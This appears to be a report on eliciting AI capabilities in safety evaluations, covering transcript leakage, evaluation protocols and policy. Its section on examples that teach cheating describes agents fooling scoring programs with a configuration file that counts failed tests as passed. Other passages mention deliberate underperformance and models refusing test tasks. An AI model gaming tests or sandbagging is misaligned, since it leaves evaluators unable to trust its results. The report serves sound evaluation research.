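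But a successful transcript is also a worked solution. If it ends up in a later model's training data, that model may have memorized the answer and need no example in its prompt. This would raise the no-example score in the controlled test and make the transcripts appear less helpful. If the no-example score had risen from 24% to 60%, a same-task transcript that raised the score to 70% would seem to add only 10 points.

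Developers can screen their training data for transcripts that give away benchmark answers. *TrajLong* (2026) describes a procedure that compares agent transcripts with benchmark tasks, looking for shared sequences of words and for paraphrases. If any part of a transcript matches, the developers discard the whole transcript and any training questions made from it. Removing only the matching passage could leave the rest of the solution in the data.

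An evaluator can't usually check a developer's training data, so it makes sense to limit what becomes public. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the others for future tests. It also suggests that benchmark developers could share written solutions only on request. Keeping the tasks off the public internet also prevents agents from looking them up during a test. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment by Scale AI in which blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%.

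### Examples that teach an agent to cheat

A transcript from a different task can show how to fool the scoring program, even though it can't leak the solution to the test task. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using programs that had passed their tests and came from small open models that had learned to cheat during training. One model usually cheated by adding a configuration file that made failed tests count as passed.

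Other agents received three, five or ten of these programs as references for new tasks. The examples contained only code, without the steps that had produced it. The researchers counted a submission as cheating if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the trick couldn't affect. With ten references from the model that favoured the configuration file, the rates were:

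| Model | Submissions that cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

GPT-5.5 rarely cheated on its first attempt, but when it failed and could try again after seeing the error messages, it cheated in about a quarter of cases.

The danger grows when successful work becomes the examples for later runs. Hu and colleagues calculated whether a small share of cheating examples would increase or decrease from one round to the next:

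R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of examples, θ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of its examples shows cheating, and u is its success rate when none do. The share of cheating examples grows if R is above 1. With five examples and a θ of 10%, R is 1.25 on hard tasks that the agent solves 40% of the time, and 0.63 on easier ones that it solves 80% of the time. Hard tasks carry more risk because they produce fewer honest successes to dilute the cheating examples. The formula assumes that agents draw their examples at random and that cheating is still rare.

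An evaluator should therefore check every example with a scoring program that the agent's files can't influence. Checking only for overlap with the test tasks would have missed all of these cases.

### What to disclose about examples

Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every successful run and has an AI judge check them for cheating. CAISI recommends that evaluators who can't publish transcripts at least describe the set-up and how they looked for cheating. When a test uses example transcripts, readers also need to know:

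- who or what produced each example, and how the evaluator selected it
- what the evaluator cut, rewrote or added, including any reasoning written afterwards
- how many examples each prompt contained, how long they were, and whether they counted towards the token budget
- how close the nearest example was to each test task, including any shared files, passwords or software
- the scores with and without examples on the same tasks, with results for each task so that others can compare them in pairs
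- how the evaluator checked the examples for leaked answers and tricks that fool the scorer
- whether the agent could use the internet, notes or results from earlier runs
- any help that an expert gave during a run, with its price in bits if possible
- whether the tasks or their solutions were public before the model's training ended
- which real users the evaluator expects to have similar transcripts

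If the examples have to stay secret, an outside reviewer could read them and confirm the answers. This may be the only option for a test of dangerous abilities, since a good transcript of an attack also helps attackers.

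## How do government institutes, developers and regulators handle elicitation?

Disclosures are easier to compare when evaluators follow similar rules, and governments have begun to write some. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a summary of its protocol for elicitation experiments and a checklist of best practices. Its Science of Evaluations team had spent two months standardising these experiments because existing methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another.

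### The UK protocol

Part of the checklist covers experimental design, which includes establishing a baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study. If a researcher wants to know whether a planning prompt helps an agent with hacking tasks, the baseline would be the same agent without the prompt, given the same tasks and token budget. A pilot on a few tasks might reveal that the scaffold cuts off the end of the prompt before anyone pays for hundreds of runs.

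AISI's researchers report results in a shared format and include experiments that found no improvement, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Including these experiments also makes the successes easier to judge, because colleagues can see how many other prompts the team tried.

The remaining items on the checklist are for researchers to find and fix glaring failures, make sure the agent has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates.

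For the separation of data, AISI's protocol is the reference in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and its guidance recommends three sets of tasks with no overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading the output |
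| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | The reported score only |

According to the guidance, tuning on the tasks used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But the suggested split between exploration, tuning and evaluation leaves few tasks for the final score when the collection is small. With AISI's 71 hacking tasks, an evaluator might use 3 for exploration, 50 for tuning and 18 for evaluation. A success rate of 50% on 18 tasks, with one attempt each, has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. It wrote the guidance mainly for tests without agents but expects many of the practices to apply to agents too.

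AISI matches its elicitation to the skills and resources of the attacker it has in mind. A beginner might use a public scaffold and give up after a few short attempts. A well-funded group could write its own scaffold, run many copies of the model and have an expert check the results. An evaluator could run the same hacking tasks with both set-ups and report two scores. AISI also sees elicitation experiments as a way to forecast that needs few resources, since a score that takes a lot of effort to reach today may indicate what later models will do with less effort.

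AISI's published list of techniques doesn't include example transcripts, though its advice on prompt design and its precautions against data leakage could both cover them.

### What 6,390 transcripts revealed

Evaluators have to know why an agent fails before they can improve it. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a study of hacking transcripts. It had given nine models from two developers ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. The pass rates looked unremarkable. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. One model, however, refused in about 30% of its attempts.

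The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then used a program to count message types and tool calls, searched for key phrases, and had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". The table lists the main problems they found and changes an evaluator could test next. Each model is identified only by a letter for its developer and a number for its order of release.

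| Model | Problem | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | Used the answer tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to refuse | Reword the instructions, or ask for a version without safeguards |
| B5 | 10% of transcripts contained a refusal, and 31% a usage-policy warning | The same |
| B1, B2, B3 | Fewer than 75% of messages used a tool; on unsolved tasks, many asked for help or gave up | Rewrite the instructions and the automatic reminder to continue |
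| A3, A4 | Hardly reasoned before acting, although the setting was "high" | Check that the setting works in this scaffold |

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports that two agents used tools in fewer than half of their messages, although they were instructed to use one every time. Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the scaffold sent it a reminder to continue. These reminders used up tokens and filled the context window, which may have lowered performance further.

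AISI did not correct the faults and rerun the tasks, so we don't know how much the scores would have risen. The agents that gave up are the hardest to interpret. Three models wrote longer messages and used fewer tools as a task went on, but an agent that had run out of ideas would do the same. To find out whether giving up caused the failures, an evaluator would have to change the reminder and see whether the agent then solved more tasks.

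Automated reading was cheap but crude. GPT-4.1 checked transcripts one message at a time, without access to hidden reasoning, and the researchers only spot-checked its answers. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100, which is affordable for a few questions. Someone still has to decide which questions to ask, so the researchers started by reading transcripts themselves.

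AISI recommends that evaluators look for evidence against their own results, use several methods and publish these checks with the scores. Other government evaluators have taken up the practice. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US centre CAISI, describes how AI tools can help evaluators find measurement problems in longer tasks.

### Following a run of 13 million tokens

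Nobody can read every message when one attempt fills hundreds of pages and involves dozens of agents. Researchers at AISI and Meridian Labs released a tool for such attempts in October 2026. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe how it turns a transcript into a timeline with links to the original messages:

1. It numbers the agent's outputs so that all later information refers to the same sequence.
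2. The evaluator selects which attempts to analyse.
3. One set of programs extracts recorded facts, such as token use and messages from people. A second set uses language models to label what the agent was doing, with categories the evaluator has defined for that type of test.
4. It stores the results in tables, which the evaluator can use to compare attempts.
5. It produces the timeline, where a reviewer can click from a label to the underlying message.

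They tried it on an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 to write a machine-learning research paper. The brief came from a finished but unpublished paper by human researchers. A main agent planned the work and launched other agents 79 times to do parts of it. These other agents produced 89% of the 13 million tokens. A person was available to solve practical problems and sent 57 messages.

The timeline began with a long period of setting up permissions and tools, and ended with repeated writing and review. Writing and review used about three-quarters of the tokens spent on new work, while developing ideas for a solution used only about 0.15%. Two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues could not confirm 18 of the finished paper's 46 references in public databases, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper.

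An evaluator could not have learned what to change from a low score on this task, but the timeline suggests several experiments. The evaluator could grant all permissions at the start, provide the human authors' reading list, or require the agent to compare several ideas before writing. These experiments would help separate three explanations that one transcript can't distinguish. The agent may tend to write rather than do research, the scaffold may support research poorly, or the agent may have developed ideas in reasoning that the transcript omits.

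The labels may also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but the model could make the same mistake five times. Each output also counted under only one label, so an idea that came up while the agent was fixing code may have counted as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues say that checking the labels' validity would require human experts to label the outputs independently.

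### Predicting ability from tasks a model has solved

Evaluators learn less from reading failures when few are left, as METR has found with its hardest tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tested whether successful transcripts can show how well a model would do on harder tasks.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They classed a task as easy if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it, and used the remaining tasks to measure each new model's ability. In the most successful method, a judge model compared two models' correct solutions to easy tasks and chose which showed more ability. The researchers then used older models, whose abilities they already knew, to convert these judgements into a prediction of the new model's ability.

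They measured ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

For 16 recent models, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. These are typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 on the ability scale. If the simple formula applies and the true success rate is 50%, an error of 0.5 could produce a prediction of 62%, and an error of 1.2 could produce one of 77%.

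The improvement over the baseline was clear in programming and hacking but not statistically significant in science or mathematics. The baseline was also easy to beat, because new models are usually better than old ones. A forecaster could beat it without reading any transcripts by assuming that progress would continue.

The method failed badly in early 2025, when it underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With an error that large, a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a predicted rate of between 5% and 11%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only roughly halved the squared error. METR had a similar problem with o1-preview, which scored poorly in a scaffold that suited older models. In both cases, evaluators relied on their experience with older models and underestimated a new kind.

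Such predictions might also help evaluators find under-elicited models. If a model's solutions to easy tasks suggest a higher score on hard tasks than it got, the evaluator could check whether it ran out of tokens, gave up or underperformed on purpose. Nobody appears to have tested this use. The study assumes that the hard-task scores it learns from are accurate, so it can't correct for poor elicitation in them.

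### What developers promise and report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is built around published risk reports. It sets out the scope and timing of these reports, what Anthropic may redact, and how external reviewers get access. It has no separate section on elicitation, so readers must consult the reports to learn how Anthropic prepared its models.

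The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) looks for such details in a comparison of eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with using flexible token limits in hacking tests and with reporting some results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

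Those details help, but a reader can't judge from them how hard the evaluators tried. Five attempts with a poor scaffold can understate a model's ability more than one attempt with a good scaffold. A reader would also want to know how many set-ups the developer tried, whether it fine-tuned the model for the test, and how many transcripts of failed attempts someone read.

Developers sometimes tell outside evaluators more than they publish. OpenAI answered METR's assurance checklist about GPT-5, for instance, and Anthropic completed a questionnaire about Claude Mythos 5.1. This makes it harder for the public to compare developers, because some of the evidence is private.

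### What the EU's Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more specific requirements. Independent experts, including working group chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, wrote it. According to the European Commission, the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

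Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers elicitation. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the Code must use methods that

- are at least state of the art
- minimise under-elicitation
- minimise deception by the model during the test
- match the abilities of people who might misuse the model
- match the way the developer expects people to use it.

The summary gives several examples of what a developer might adapt: computing budgets, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

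What counts as "state of the art" changes over time. AISI raised its token limit for hacking tests 20-fold in its March 2026 study, so a limit that seemed high when the Code appeared in July 2025 may now be too low. The last two requirements can also conflict, because an ordinary customer may type a single request while a criminal group may spend weeks on a scaffold. A developer may need a separate test for each.

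METR (2025) outlines a framework that a company might use to put the Code into practice, with passages cross-referenced to the Code. The outline includes trigger points for lighter and full evaluations, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and safety margins to go with state-of-the-art elicitation.

Neither summary lists example transcripts among the measures, but they would presumably count as part of the prompt. If so, whether the Code's standard calls for them would depend on whether likely misusers have such transcripts.

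### How much elicitation is enough?

Evaluators disagree about whether to aim for what a realistic user would achieve or for the highest performance anyone can reach. They differ partly because their tests have different purposes, and the same organisation may take both positions. AISI writes that identifying dangerous abilities requires testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities", yet it also adjusts its elicitation to particular attackers. The International Network asks for elicitation to a level relevant to the test's purpose, and is more explicit that this isn't always the upper limit.

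The argument for setting up a model as a realistic user would is that the score should describe performance that could occur in practice. A company choosing a customer-service agent learns little from a score that took specialists a month to achieve. Extensive tuning can also fit the set-up so closely to the test that the score overstates how well the model would perform elsewhere. Evaluators also cannot be sure they have found the highest performance the model can reach.

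Those who favour the highest score reply that evaluators don't know who the users will be. A test modelled on an average attacker would underestimate the danger from the most skilled attackers, who may also publish what they find.

One way to set a limit is to ask, as Redwood Research does, whether the testers are more capable than the attackers they stand in for. Redwood also considers the possibility that outsiders will publish better scaffolds or training methods. The testers can read the same research, so a strong team should stay ahead of lone terrorists. This works only if the testers repeat the test as methods improve and the developer can act on the new result. A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Matching a realistic attacker, plus a safety margin, may therefore be enough for a hosted model,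 while a model with downloadable weights calls for elicitation much closer to its highest performance.

Cost limits both approaches. UK AISI's work on computing budgets suggests that caps which once seemed reasonable now prevent agents from showing substantial ability. But raising the caps leaves less money for repeated attempts, other scaffolds and people to read the transcripts. According to its list of publications, UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. This saves money on attempts that would add little information, but it doesn't show whether a different scaffold would have scored higher. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with little money should take first.

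Outside evaluators also depend on the access a developer gives them. If they can only see inputs and outputs, they can try prompts, tools and scaffolds, but they can't fine-tune the model, which was the more effective method in tests of artificial sandbagging. They may also be unable to turn off safeguards or read the model's reasoning. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gives a rough idea of how much hidden reasoning matters. When the judge couldn't see the reasoning, the squared error of its predictions rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming and from 0.20 to 0.75 in hacking. An outsider with limited access may therefore be able to estimate quite well what a customer could do with the model, but not what someone who had stolen the weights could do.

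Finally, the set-up that brings out the best in one model may not suit another, which makes comparisons difficult. The International Network separates two parts of the problem. Evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. Here are invented results for two models:

| | Same prompt and scaffold | Best set-up found for each model |
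|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 50% |
| Model B | 38% | 61% |

Model A is the better choice for someone who will use the standard scaffold unchanged, but Model B is the greater concern if skilled people may adapt the scaffold. Both columns are correct, but a leaderboard with only the first would rank the models in the wrong order for a safety decision.

The second column is a fair comparison only if the evaluator put similar effort into both models. If they tried 30 set-ups for Model B and 3 for Model A, the extra attempts may explain part of the 11-point difference. An evaluator could fix the number of working hours, set-ups and tokens for each model in advance, and publish the score after each stage. If Model B's score was still rising when the time ran out, readers would know that 61% was probably too low an estimate of its capability.
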